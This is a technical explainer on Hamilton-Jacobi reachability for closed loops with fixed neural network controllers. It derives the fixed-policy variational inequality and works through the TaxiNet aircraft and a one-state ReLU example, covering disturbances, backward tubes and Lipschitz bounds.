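# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for a closed loop with a fixed neural network controller

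## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a mathematical method for checking the safety of systems that move, such as aircraft, cars and robots. An engineer supplies the equations of motion and the set of states the system must never enter, and the method returns every starting state from which the system could end up there. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists aircraft auto-landing, aerial refuelling and path planning for many vehicles among its applications. Most of this work looks for the best controller. A smaller body of work takes an existing controller, typically a trained neural network with fixed weights, and computes the starting states from which it fails.

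A common benchmark for the second kind of work is a taxiing aircraft. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport at a steady 5 m/s while a camera on its right wing photographs the runway. From each image, a neural network, known as TaxiNet after a Boeing system, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A short formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) sets two requirements for this aircraft: it must not leave the runway, and the controller must guide it towards the centre. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) treated the first requirement as a reachability problem, asking from which starting positions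 and headings the network takes the aircraft off the runway. Some starts do lead off the runway, because the network's position estimate goes wrong near one painted side marking and the aircraft steers over the edge. Reachability analysis covers all starts at once, whereas a simulation tests one at a time.

### From an aircraft to a set of states

The state x is the list of numbers that fixes where the system is and how it will move next. For the aircraft there are three: the crosstrack error p_x, which is the sideways distance from the centreline, the distance p_y along the runway, and the heading error θ. The control u is the input the controller chooses, here the rate of turn. The equations of motion, or dynamics, give the velocity of the state. In the version of Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability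 Analysis*, the sideways speed is v sin θ, the forward speed is v cos θ, and the heading changes at rate u. (Chakraborty and Bansal print the sine and cosine the other way round, which does not fit a heading measured from the centreline.)

Many systems also have a disturbance d, a bounded outside input such as a crosswind. The state then moves with velocity f(x, u, d), and the analysis assumes that d always takes the worst value within its bounds.

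A policy π is a fixed rule that assigns a control to every state. For the aircraft, π covers the whole chain from state to image to estimates to steering. The last step is the formula u = tan(−0.74 p̂_x − 0.44 θ̂), where the hats mark the network's estimates and the angles are in degrees. This chain is a function of the state only while the surroundings, such as the runway and the time of day, stay the same. Once π supplies the control, the system is a closed loop with velocity F(x, d) = f(x, π(x), d), and the disturbance d is the only free input.

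A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given start, and the horizon T is the time at which the analysis ends. The failure set contains the states the system must not enter. Chakraborty and Bansal use all states with |p_x| ≥ 10 m, where the aircraft is off the runway. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which the system enters the failure set at some time within the horizon. An aircraft that leaves the runway after four seconds and is back on it after ten has still failed, and checking only the tenth second would miss this. Bansal and colleagues use "set" for arrival at exactly the final time and "tube" for arrival at any time up to it. The tube is called "backward" because the computation starts from the unsafe states and collects every state that leads to them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) contrasts this with forward analysis,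 which starts from the initial states and follows where they lead.

These sets can have awkward shapes, so a computer needs a flexible way to store them. Hamilton-Jacobi methods store a set as the region where a function is at most 0, much as a map of terrain heights stores a coastline as the contour at sea level. A set stored this way can have any number of separate pieces, and they can merge without any change in how the set is recorded. The function for the failure set is called the failure function, l(x), and is usually the signed distance, which is the distance to the failure set for a state outside it and minus the distance to the set's boundary for a state inside. On the runway this gives l(x) = 10 − |p_x|, so an aircraft 3 m from the centreline has l = 7, and one that has overshot the edge by 2 m has l = −2. A different requirement would give a different failure set. *Formal Analysis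 and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) records that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that it should always track the centreline to within 1.5 m, which would make the function 1.5 − |p_x| and the tube considerably larger.

The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value of l along the trajectory that starts at state x at time t and runs until T. The tube is the region where V ≤ 0 at the starting time. A positive V is the margin by which the system stays safe. For example, an aircraft 6 m right of the centreline has a margin of 4 m. If it drifts outward at a constant 1 m/s with three seconds left, its margin shrinks to 1 m, so V = 1. With five seconds left, it ends up 1 m off the runway, so V = −1.

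### The equation for the best possible controller

In the standard theory the control is free, and V is the optimal value function, meaning the closest approach when the control maximizes it and the disturbance minimizes it. In the definition that Bansal and colleagues use, the disturbance may respond to the current control but not to future controls. This deliberately gives the disturbance a small advantage at every moment, because a safety guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

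An equation for V follows from looking one short time step δ ahead. The closest approach from now on is either the margin at this moment or the closest approach counted from a moment later, whichever is smaller. Over the step, V changes by δ times its rate of change along the motion. Call that rate ∂V/∂t + H, where the first part comes from the clock and the second from the movement of the state. Then, approximately,

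V = min{ l, V + δ(∂V/∂t + H) }.

Subtracting V from both sides, dividing the second entry by the positive number δ (which does not affect whether the smaller entry is zero) and letting δ shrink gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H(x, t, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

H is the Hamiltonian. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the value rises fastest, away from danger. Its dot product with the velocity f is the rate at which the system's motion changes the value. The control u maximizes this rate, and the disturbance d minimizes it. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the time left. As time passes, there are fewer chances to fail, so the value at a fixed state can only stay the same or rise.

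The second entry, l − V, keeps the value from exceeding the present margin. An aircraft 2 m from the edge, for example, cannot have a closest approach of 3 m. The smaller of the two entries is zero at every state and time. If V is below l, the worst moment is still ahead, so the first entry is zero and the value stays constant along the optimal trajectory; if V equals l, the worst moment is now. The condition at time T gives the value when no time is left, and a solver works backward from it. Without the l − V entry, the equation would describe arrival at exactly time T, which gives the reachable set instead of the reachable tube. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) adds a second, similar bound for tasks in which the system must reach a goal and avoid obstacles, either of which may move.

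### Kinks, steepness and the shape of a network

The equation contains the gradient of V, which may not exist everywhere. Even the runway's failure function has no gradient on the centreline. Its cross-section is shaped like a tent 10 m high, with a sharp ridge where the nearest edge switches from left to right.

Requiring the equation to hold only away from such kinks allows too many solutions. *An Introduction to Viscosity Solutions for Fully Nonlinear PDE* (Katzourakis, 2014) illustrates this with functions on the interval from −1 to 1 that are zero at both ends and have slope +1 or −1 wherever they have a slope. One is a tent of height 1. Folding its top half downward at height ½ gives another, with two smaller peaks and a valley between them, and each further fold gives one more.

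A viscosity solution must also satisfy a condition at the kinks. Wherever a smooth curve touches the graph from above or below, the equation must hold as an inequality, with the curve's slope in place of the missing one. For the equation |u′| − 1 = 0, a curve touching from above must have a slope of size at most 1, and a curve touching from below must have a slope of size at least 1. At the tip of the tent, every smooth curve that touches from above meets this condition, and no smooth curve can touch from below. In the valley of the folded tent, a horizontal line touches from below with slope 0, which violates the condition. The plain tent, which gives the distance to the nearer end, is therefore the only viscosity solution. The name comes from an older technique of adding a small smoothing term, like the viscosity of a fluid, and letting it shrink to zero. For the avoidance problem, *Extending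 and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution of the variational inequality, assuming that f is continuous, grows in size at most in proportion to the size of the state, and is Lipschitz in x on every bounded region.

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest L for which |g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L|a − b| holds for every pair of inputs a and b. It is the largest factor by which g can magnify the distance between two inputs. The slope of a function with a finite constant can change abruptly, but the function's value at one point still limits its values nearby. The runway's failure function has L = 1, because moving one metre changes the distance to the edge by at most one metre. The square root has no finite constant near zero, where its graph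 becomes vertical. When the dynamics satisfy the Lipschitz condition, each starting state has exactly one trajectory under given inputs, so "the closest approach from this state" is unambiguous. The constant also measures how sensitive a controller is to errors in its input. In the aircraft's steering formula, an error of one metre in the estimated offset shifts the commanded angle by 0.74 degrees, and a steeper formula would shift it further.

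A feedforward ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of offsets. Every layer but the last then replaces each negative number in the result with zero. This operation, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). In one test, Lin and colleagues use a small network with three inputs (the position and heading of a rover), two layers of 128 units, one output (the rate of turn), and about 17,000 weights and offsets.

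With two inputs, the graph of a single unit looks like a sheet of paper with one straight crease, level on one side and tilted upward on the other. Adding and stacking many units gives a surface of flat facets that meet along creases. Within a facet, no unit switches on or off, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. The network is continuous across creases because max(0, z) has no jump. Since there are finitely many facets, it also has a finite Lipschitz constant, which the steepest facet determines. An image-based controller can take this form as well. For the taxiing aircraft, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses a single network of seven ReLU layers to represent both how the camera image is produced and how the controller responds to it.

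### Two questions about safety

The optimal value function shows whether any controller could keep the aircraft safe from a given state. It doesn't show whether a particular controller does, and the two answers can differ at the same state. For example, suppose the aircraft is 8 m right of the centreline and 2 m from the edge, moving at 5 m/s with its nose pointing 20 degrees outward, and can turn at up to 0.2 radians per second. If it turns back as hard as possible, it drifts another 1.5 m outward before it runs parallel to the runway, and stays on with 0.5 m to spare. Under a policy that turns at half that rate, it drifts 3 m and leaves the runway by 1 m. The optimal value at this state is about 0.5, and the value under the policy is about −1.

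The best controller can choose any action the policy can, so the value under the policy is never higher than the optimal value, and the policy's tube contains the optimal tube. No controller, including the network, can therefore keep the system safe from a state inside the optimal tube, but a state outside it may still be unsafe under the network. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for an unlimited horizon. A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, some control signal keeps the system inside forever, and forward invariant under π if every trajectory that π produces from inside the set stays inside. A finite horizon gives a weaker guarantee, since a state outside a 20-second tube is only guaranteed to be safe for 20 seconds.

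Chakraborty and Bansal compare the aircraft's tube with that of an "ideal" system, which has the same steering formula but perfect position estimates. The comparison isolates the harm caused by the vision network's errors. The ideal system's tube may differ from the optimal tube, because the best possible steering might do better than this formula.

Someone certifying a finished product needs the answer to the second question, because the network will steer the aircraft even if a better controller exists. Boeing's 1.5 m requirement likewise applies to TaxiNet itself. The outside team from Berkeley that analysed the system at first received the trained network without a description of its training images, so it had to start by finding out what the network did. To pose the second question, we replace the maximum over u in the variational inequality with the network's output.

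The first question is still useful after training. Wang and colleagues describe safety filters, which monitor a controller and override it when its next action would endanger the system. The optimal value function can determine both when to override the controller and what action to take instead. But adding a filter creates a new fixed policy, made up of the network and the filter together, and a certifier would want to know where that policy fails.

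## Replacing the optimal control with the network

When the policy is fixed, π(x) is the only possible value of u, so the maximum over u drops out of the variational inequality and the closed-loop field F(x, d) replaces f(x, u, d). The solution of the new equation is the policy value function, which gives the smallest value of l along the trajectory under the policy and the most harmful disturbance within the bounds.

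### Deriving the equation

A disturbance signal d(·) assigns a value of d to every moment from t to T. Under a fixed policy, each signal produces exactly one trajectory ξ from the state x, so the value is

V(x, t) = min over d(·), min over τ from t to T, of l(ξ(τ)).

The one-step argument for the best controller carries over. In a short step δ the state moves to about x + δF(x, d), and from there the disturbance faces the same problem again. Therefore, approximately,

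V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over d of V(x + δF(x, d), t + δ) }.

To first order, V(x + δF, t + δ) equals V(x, t) + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V · F(x, d)). Only the last term depends on d, so the minimum over d applies to that term alone. The remaining steps are the same as for the best controller and give

min{ ∂V/∂t + min over d of ∇V · F(x, d), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The fixed-policy Hamiltonian is thus H = min over d of ∇V · F(x, d). Lin and colleagues use the same form and treat the error in the state estimate as a second adversarial input that acts through the network.

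For the taxiing aircraft, only one term differs from the standard Hamiltonian. Write β₁, β₂ and β₃ for the components of ∇V along p_x, p_y and θ, and let the aircraft turn at up to ū radians per second. With free control,

H = β₁ v sin θ + β₂ v cos θ + |β₃| ū,

because the best controller turns at the full rate in whichever direction raises V. With the policy in place, the last term becomes β₃ π(x). The network may turn too gently, which makes this term smaller than |β₃| ū, or the wrong way, which makes it negative.

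The equation uses only the network's output at each state, not its weights or the derivative of π. Nothing in the equation prevents the controller from being a network. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) lists Hamilton-Jacobi methods among the traditional techniques that do not consider networks, which was a fair description of practice at the time.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, arrive at a closely related equation for discrete-time systems without a disturbance. They also note that the minimum and maximum disappear once the policy is fixed. They use the opposite sign convention, with positive values for unsafe states. In the convention used here, their equation is V(x) = min{ l(x), V(next state) }, so the value now is the lower of the present margin and the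 value one step later.

In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, So, Serlin and colleagues (2023) give a version of the equation for continuous time and an unlimited horizon. It has no ∂V/∂t term, because the time left never changes. It also has no final condition, so it allows false solutions. Any constant lower than every value of l has zero gradient and satisfies the equation, although it would give every state the same label, safe or unsafe. When the horizon is finite, the condition V(x, T) = l(x) excludes such constants.

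### One player instead of two

When the control is free, the standard problem is a game between the control and the disturbance, and the order of their moves can matter. Take ẋ = ud, where each input is either −1 or +1, and suppose V rises with x at slope 1, so that the Hamiltonian is the value of ud when both sides play optimally. The disturbance can always make this product −1 if it moves second, while the control can always make it +1 if it moves second. The Isaacs condition requires both orders to give the same result. It holds for systems of the form f₀(x) + f₁(x, u) + f₂(x, d), which *FAQs*, a help page from Carnegie Mellon's Intent Lab, calls separable dynamics.

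Where the condition fails, an analyst has to decide what each player knows. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) compares four options. The players could commit to their whole signals in advance, they could react to the current state, the disturbance could react to the control up to the present moment, or the disturbance could also see the control's future. The standard theory uses the third option. Its value is no higher than the value when the players react to the state, so the tube may be slightly too large but never too small.

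Fixing the policy removes this choice. The control is a known function of the state, so whoever picks the disturbance signal at the start can work out every later state and control, and gains no information by watching the controller. All four arrangements therefore give the same V, whether or not the dynamics are separable, and the small advantage the disturbance has in the standard theory no longer affects V.

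Another source of pessimism remains. If an engineer models an unknown but constant quantity, such as the aircraft's mass, as a disturbance, the analysis allows it to jump from moment to moment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can be excessively pessimistic for quantities that change slowly or not at all.

### No disturbance: one trajectory per state

When there is no disturbance, the minimum over d also drops out, leaving H = ∇V · F(x), which is linear in ∇V. The optimal-control Hamiltonian is not linear in ∇V because its term |β₃| ū contains an absolute value.

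The first entry of the inequality, set to zero, becomes

∂V/∂t + F(x) · ∇V = 0,

which is an advection equation. The same equation describes dye in a steady current, where each parcel of water keeps its concentration as it moves. Here the closed loop is the current. By the chain rule, the left-hand side is the rate at which V changes for someone travelling along a trajectory, so V stays constant along the way. The second entry adds a running minimum. As a solver works backward from T, it carries each value back along the flow and lowers it wherever l is smaller.

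With the network fixed, each state has one trajectory, and V is the smallest value of l along it. Chakraborty and Bansal define their value function this way. Simulating the closed loop once from a given state is enough to find V there, so solving the partial differential equation is optional.

The equation is still worth solving on a grid when the answer must cover a whole region. A grid with 101 points along each of the aircraft's three state variables has 1,030,301 states. Because the policy doesn't change with time, the solver needs the network's output only once per state. Simulating 20 seconds from each state, with ten control updates per second, would take about 206 million outputs, and for TaxiNet each output requires a rendered camera image. Simulation is better for a handful of starting states. It avoids interpolation error between grid points, works in any number of dimensions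 and provides a check on the solver.

### A worked example with one state

Consider the system ẋ = x + u + d with |u| ≤ 1. Without control, the state moves away from zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero, much as a pencil balanced on its tip falls faster the further it leans. The failure set is |x| ≥ 2, so l(x) = 2 − |x|. The policy is a ReLU network with two hidden units:

π(x) = −0.8 [ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1].

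Below x = −0.5 both units output zero, and π = 0.8. Between −0.5 and 0.5 only the first unit is active, and π = −0.8(2x + 1 − 1) = −1.6x. Above 0.5 both units are active, the difference between them is 2, and π = −0.8. The network always pushes x towards zero, but with at most 80 percent of the available control.

Suppose first that d = 0. In the middle region the velocity is x − 1.6x = −0.6x, and the state settles towards zero. Above 0.5 the velocity is x − 0.8. It is negative up to x = 0.8, zero there and positive beyond, so 0.8 is a tipping point. From a start x₀ above it, the distance to the tipping point grows exponentially:

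x(t) = 0.8 + (x₀ − 0.8)eᵗ.

The failure set begins 1.2 units beyond the tipping point. The state arrives there within the horizon if (x₀ − 0.8)e^T ≥ 1.2, which means x₀ ≥ 0.8 + 1.2e^(−T). The system behaves identically on the negative side, so the tube is

|x| ≥ 0.8 + 1.2e^(−T).

For T = 1, the boundary is 0.8 + 0.441 = 1.241. With a longer horizon, the boundary moves inward because trajectories that leave the tipping point more slowly also have time to fail, but it never passes 0.8.

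The value function has a formula too. Let s = T − t be the time left. For |x| ≤ 0.8 the state never moves outward, so the worst moment is now and V = 2 − |x|. For x ≥ 0.8 the worst moment is the last one, and

V = 2 − [0.8 + (x − 0.8)eˢ] = 1.2 − (x − 0.8)eˢ.

This V satisfies the equation. Since s falls as t rises, ∂V/∂t = (x − 0.8)eˢ. The gradient −eˢ times the velocity x − 0.8 is −(x − 0.8)eˢ, so the two terms cancel. At x = 0.8 the slope jumps from −1 to −eˢ, a kind of kink that viscosity solutions allow.

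### Adding a disturbance

Many disturbances simply add to the velocity, each within its own limits. Then F(x, d) = F(x) + Σ gᵢ(x)dᵢ with |dᵢ| ≤ d̄ᵢ, where F(x) is the field without disturbance and gᵢ(x) is the direction in which the i-th disturbance pushes the state. The expression to minimize is

∇V · F(x) + Σ (∇V · gᵢ)dᵢ.

Each dᵢ appears in only one term, so the terms can be minimized separately. If ∇V · gᵢ is positive, the worst choice is dᵢ = −d̄ᵢ; if it is negative, the worst choice is +d̄ᵢ. Either way the term contributes −|∇V · gᵢ| d̄ᵢ, and

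H = ∇V · F(x) − Σ |∇V · gᵢ(x)| d̄ᵢ.

For example, a crosswind that can push the aircraft sideways at up to w metres per second subtracts |β₁|w from H. The wind matters most where a small sideways shift would greatly reduce the margin. The absolute values make H nonlinear again, so the equation no longer transports V along a single velocity field known in advance.

CMU Intent Lab applies the same sign rule to two vehicles on a possible collision course. Each vehicle's turn rate and acceleration take their maximum or minimum values, depending on the signs of the factors multiplying them. The page defines the Hamiltonian with the control maximizing but works the example with the control minimizing, so the example's signs must be reversed for an avoidance problem. If one vehicle has a fixed network policy, the network's outputs replace that vehicle's two rules, and only the other vehicle's rules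 remain.

The formula fails for disturbances that enter the dynamics nonlinearly. An important example is an error in the state estimate, which passes through the network before it affects the motion.

In the one-state example, let |d| ≤ 0.1. On the positive side V falls as x grows, so the gradient is negative and the worst disturbance is +0.1, a constant outward push. Above 0.5 the velocity becomes x − 0.8 + 0.1 = x − 0.7. The tipping point moves in to 0.7, which lies 1.3 from the failure set, and the tube grows to

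|x| ≥ 0.7 + 1.3e^(−T).

For T = 1 the boundary is 0.7 + 0.478 = 1.178. The disturbance cannot carry a state from the middle region out to the tipping point, because the outward velocity in that region is at most −0.6x + 0.1, which is negative when x > 1/6.

### Turning the gradient into a counterexample

An engineer can also use the sign rule to look for a failure from any state with V ≤ 0. At each step, they read the gradient of V at the current state and time, set each dᵢ to its worst value and advance the simulation by a short time. Lin and colleagues describe the resulting signals as concrete counterexamples. A simulation that ends in the failure set proves, to within the simulation's own accuracy, that the model can fail from that starting state, even if the computed V contains numerical errors.

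For x₀ = 1.2 and T = 1, with no disturbance, the state reaches 0.8 + 0.4e = 1.887 after one second, 0.113 short of the failure set. If d = +0.1 throughout, the state enters the failure set after 0.96 seconds and reaches 0.7 + 0.5e = 2.059 by the end.

Random testing would almost certainly miss this failure. If a tester draws d uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 every hundredth of a second, the pushes largely cancel, and the final position varies with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Failure would require a deviation about eleven times as large, which a steady push in one direction easily produces.

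Lin and colleagues observed the same weakness in a rover with a conventional planning-based controller and errors in its state estimate. They ran 10,000 simulations from each grid state with random errors and recorded the lowest margin. These simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi computation found. The recorded margins had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs of the same kind would probably have helped little.

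### Running the closed loop backward in time

With the policy fixed, the backward reachable tube of the closed loop is the forward reachable tube of the reversed loop, started from every state in the failure set. In the reversed loop, the state moves with velocity −F(x, d). If some trajectory of the original loop leads from x into the failure set, then playing it and its disturbance signal backward gives a trajectory of the reversed loop from the failure set to x. The converse also holds.

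In the example without disturbance, the reversed velocity is 0.8 − x for x above 0.5. A state that starts at the edge of the failure set, x = 2, is at 0.8 + 1.2e^(−s) after s seconds of reversed time. This is the boundary found earlier, and it never passes the tipping point because it only approaches 0.8.

Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* proves the exchange for any system whose trajectories exist and are unique in both directions of time. Bansal and colleagues mention the counterpart for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, where a change of variables turns the initial-condition problem for a forward set into a final-condition problem. Lin and colleagues used the exchange to obtain a backward tube from NNV, a verification tool that propagates sets forward.

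To evaluate the reversed field −F(x, d), a computer runs the network from input to output at the current state and changes the sign of the resulting velocity. This avoids the difficulty described in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, according to which a network's nonlinearity and matrix dimensions make it impossible to propagate sets backward through the loop. That difficulty arises when a method must find all the inputs that could have produced a given network output, as a backward step in discrete time requires.

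#### Why forward analysis also works for a fixed policy

With the policy fixed, ordinary forward analysis is also enough to decide whether a given set of initial states is safe. Mitchell shows that forward and backward tubes give the same answer when every free input takes its worst value. Only the backward tube is reliable when the control can be chosen to keep the system safe.

His example is a point that moves right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at any speed up to 1. It starts at a horizontal position between 0 and 2 and a height between −4 and 4. The unsafe rectangle spans horizontal positions 5 to 7 and heights −2 to 2. The point can avoid the rectangle from every starting position, because it has at least three seconds before reaching it and needs at most a little over two to move above or below it.

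The corresponding forward tube contains each state that, for every steering signal, can be reached from some start. The state at horizontal position 5 and height 0 belongs to it. The height changes by at most 3 in three seconds under any steering signal, so some start at horizontal position 2 has the right height to arrive there. But that start depends on the signal, and no single start reaches the state under every signal. The forward tube overlaps the unsafe rectangle and raises a false alarm. This mismatch cannot occur under a fixed policy, because the policy determines the steering from each start.

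#### Errors that grow in reverse

Replacing the optimal control with the network doesn't make backward tubes easy to compute accurately. Trajectories that converge forward in time spread apart backward in time, and small numerical errors grow as they do. Mitchell illustrates this with a toggle circuit, an electronic component whose output has twice the period of its input. Forward analysis of the circuit works well because errors shrink quickly. He estimates that errors in a backward analysis could grow by a factor of e^1000 or more over a very short interval. Changing the algorithm doesn't remove this sensitivity, because it is a property of the set being computed.

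This matters for trained policies because a good controller usually makes trajectories converge. In the middle region of the one-state example, distances between trajectories shrink at a rate of 0.6 per second, so an error carried backward for ten seconds would grow by a factor of e⁶, about 400. This growth does not affect the tube's boundary, which lies above 0.8, where trajectories move apart in forward time and backward errors shrink. An obstacle on the runway centreline would be a harder case, because a controller that steers aircraft onto the centreline would bring them to the obstacle from many starting states. A small error at the obstacle's edge could then move the tube's boundary a long way.

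### How much of the danger comes from the policy

V_π denotes the policy value and V* the optimal value. The proof that V_π ≤ V* is short when there is no disturbance. From an initial state x, the policy produces a trajectory ξ and the control signal u(τ) = π(ξ(τ)). This signal stays within the control limits, so it is one of the signals over which V* takes its maximum. V* is therefore at least as large as the value this signal achieves, which is V_π.

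A disturbance complicates the argument because, in the standard game, it may follow a rule for responding to the control. Against any such rule, the controller can apply the policy's output, hold it for a short time, and update it at each step. The rule then produces a particular disturbance signal. As the steps shrink, the trajectory approaches the one that the policy produces under that signal, whose lowest margin is at least V_π because V_π is the minimum over all signals. The controller can therefore secure a margin arbitrarily close to V_π against every rule, and again V_π ≤ V*. When So and colleagues use a policy's value function as a control barrier function, a kind of safety certificate, they rely on the same ordering.

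In the one-state example, the best control on the positive side is u = −1, and the velocity without disturbance is x − 1. The tipping point moves out to 1. The failure set begins one unit beyond it, so the optimal tube is |x| ≥ 1 + e^(−T), with its boundary at |x| = 1.368 for T = 1. A disturbance of up to 0.1 moves the tipping point back to 0.9.

| Control | Disturbance | Tipping point | Boundary of the tube | Boundary for T = 1 |
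|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | None | 1.0 | 1 + e^(−T) | 1.368 |
| Best possible | Up to 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 1.1e^(−T) | 1.305 |
| Network | None | 0.8 | 0.8 + 1.2e^(−T) | 1.241 |
| Network | Up to 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 1.3e^(−T) | 1.178 |

The start x₀ = 1.3 illustrates the gap between the tubes. In calm conditions, the state enters the failure set after 0.88 seconds under the network, but full control holds it to 1 + 0.3e = 1.815 after one second. A safe outcome is therefore physically possible from this start with a different policy. From x₀ = 1.4, even full control ends in failure within the second, so retraining could not help unless the actuator were also stronger.

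The gap is 0.2(1 − e^(−T)) wide, or 0.126 for T = 1, where 0.2 is the share of the control that the network never uses. The disturbance does not change this width, but both tubes must assume the same disturbance. Comparing the network at 1.178 with undisturbed optimal control at 1.368 would give a gap of 0.190 and attribute part of the wind's effect to the network.

Chakraborty and Bansal measured a related gap for the aircraft by comparing the real network with perfect position estimates. They drew the tubes for starts 110, 160 and 210 metres along the runway. The states that were unsafe only with the network lay mainly near the left and right edges. When the aircraft is close to an edge and points away from the centreline, the camera image shows little of the runway and the network's estimates become inaccurate. For starts at 160 metres, a map of the network's estimation errors closely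 resembled the part of the tube containing these extra unsafe states.

They found that the tube with perfect estimates lay entirely inside the network's tube, and wrote that they had expected this. The containment is a finding about this network and formula. The inequality between V_π and V* doesn't guarantee it, because the steering isn't optimal even with perfect estimates. An estimator that exaggerated the aircraft's offset would make the formula steer back harder, which might save some starts that accurate estimates would lose.

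The optimal tube is a demanding benchmark for a controller that sees only images because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the standard theory assumes that the controller knows the true state. From any starting state in the gap, some sequence of controls would have kept the aircraft safe, but the camera image may not contain enough information to choose it. Where it does not, closing the gap would take a better sensor as well as a better network.

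## What the network's kinks, jumps and steepness do to the solution

A solver computes the policy value function V at a finite number of states, and an engineer relies on it at the states in between. This is reasonable only if V changes gradually. The network affects how gradually V changes because it is part of the closed-loop field F(x, d) = f(x, π(x), d), so a steep network can make V steep. The creases of a ReLU network matter much less than one might expect. Controllers that choose among a few discrete commands are the hard case, because a jump in the control can make V jump.

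### How fast the value can change

Take two starting states x and y, let the same disturbance signal act on both, and call the trajectories ξ and ζ. The distance between them starts at |x − y|. It grows no faster than the difference between the two velocities, which is at most L_F times the distance, where L_F is the Lipschitz constant of F in x. Therefore

|ξ(τ) − ζ(τ)| ≤ |x − y| + L_F ∫ |ξ(r) − ζ(r)| dr, with r running from t to τ.

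Grönwall's inequality says that a quantity with this property can't outgrow the exponential that satisfies the relation with equality:

|ξ(τ) − ζ(τ)| ≤ e^(L_F(τ − t)) |x − y|.

The failure function magnifies distances by at most its own constant L_l. At every moment up to T, the margins along the two trajectories therefore differ by at most L_l e^(L_F(T − t)) |x − y|. If two functions never differ by more than some amount, their minima don't either, and this applies to the minimum over time as well as the minimum over disturbance signals. For a start at time 0, V thus has a Lipschitz constant of at most

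L_l · e^(L_F·T).

This bound implies that V is continuous for every ReLU policy, provided that f is Lipschitz in the state and the control. It also implies that if V(x) = m > 0, every initial state closer to x than m divided by the constant in the bound is safe too.

To find L_F, an engineer usually works from the parts. Moving from one state to another changes the velocity directly, by at most L_x per unit of distance, and also changes the network's output by at most L_π per unit, which the dynamics magnify by at most L_u. So

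L_F ≤ L_x + L_u·L_π.

In the one-state example ẋ = x + u + d, L_x and L_u are both 1 and the network's steepest slope is 1.6 in size, so the estimate of L_F is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The true L_F is only 1, because the network's control opposes the system's outward motion. The slope of F is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 between the creases at −0.5 and 0.5, and 1 outside them. For T = 2, the estimate gives a bound of e^5.2, about 181, while the true L_F gives e², about 7.4. The smaller bound is exact, because V falls with slope −e² beyond the tipping point at 0.8. If a state has a margin of 0.5, the exact bound certifies all starts within 0.068 of it, but the loose bound certifies only those within 0.003.

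### Giving the control credit for stabilizing

Even the exact L_F can give a far too pessimistic bound, because it is equally large whether trajectories converge or diverge quickly. Suppose we replace the network in the example with a steeper one that also pushes inward with strength 0.8, but reaches that strength at |x| = 0.05, so its slope in the middle is −16. The slope of F there is −15, L_F is 15, and the bound for T = 2 is e^30, about 10¹³. But V is the same for both networks, because below the tipping point the state still never moves outward, and above it the two networks give the same output.

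The one-sided Lipschitz constant μ avoids this problem. It is the smallest number for which

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ μ |x − y|²

holds for every pair of states. The left-hand side is half the rate at which the squared distance between the two states changes, and it is positive only when they move apart. The distance therefore grows by at most a factor e^(μt), and μ can replace L_F in the bound on V. For the steep network μ is 1, which gives the correct factor of 7.4. If μ is negative, all trajectories converge, and the constant of V is simply L_l, since the worst difference in margin is the one at the start. For a smooth field, μ is the largest value over all states of the logarithmic norm, or matrix measure, of the matrix of partial derivatives. When distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, this is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix's symmetric part.

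The value of μ depends on the units, as the taxiing aircraft illustrates. With perfect position estimates and small angles, the offset p changes at 5θ metres per second and the heading error θ at −0.013p − 0.44θ radians per second. Measured in metres and radians, L_F is about 5.0 and μ about 2.3. Over 20 seconds, these give factors of about 4 × 10⁴³ and 7 × 10¹⁹, although the controller is steering the aircraft onto the centreline the whole time. Now let one radian count as 19.6 metres, so that the squared distance between two states is p² + 385θ², where p and θ stand for the differences in offset and heading. Half its rate of change is

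5pθ + 385θ(−0.013p − 0.44θ) ≈ −169θ².

The two terms in pθ cancel, the result is never positive, and μ is 0. A metre of offset at the start then changes V by at most one metre, and a degree of heading changes it by at most 0.34 metres. The large factors came from the units rather than from the aircraft.

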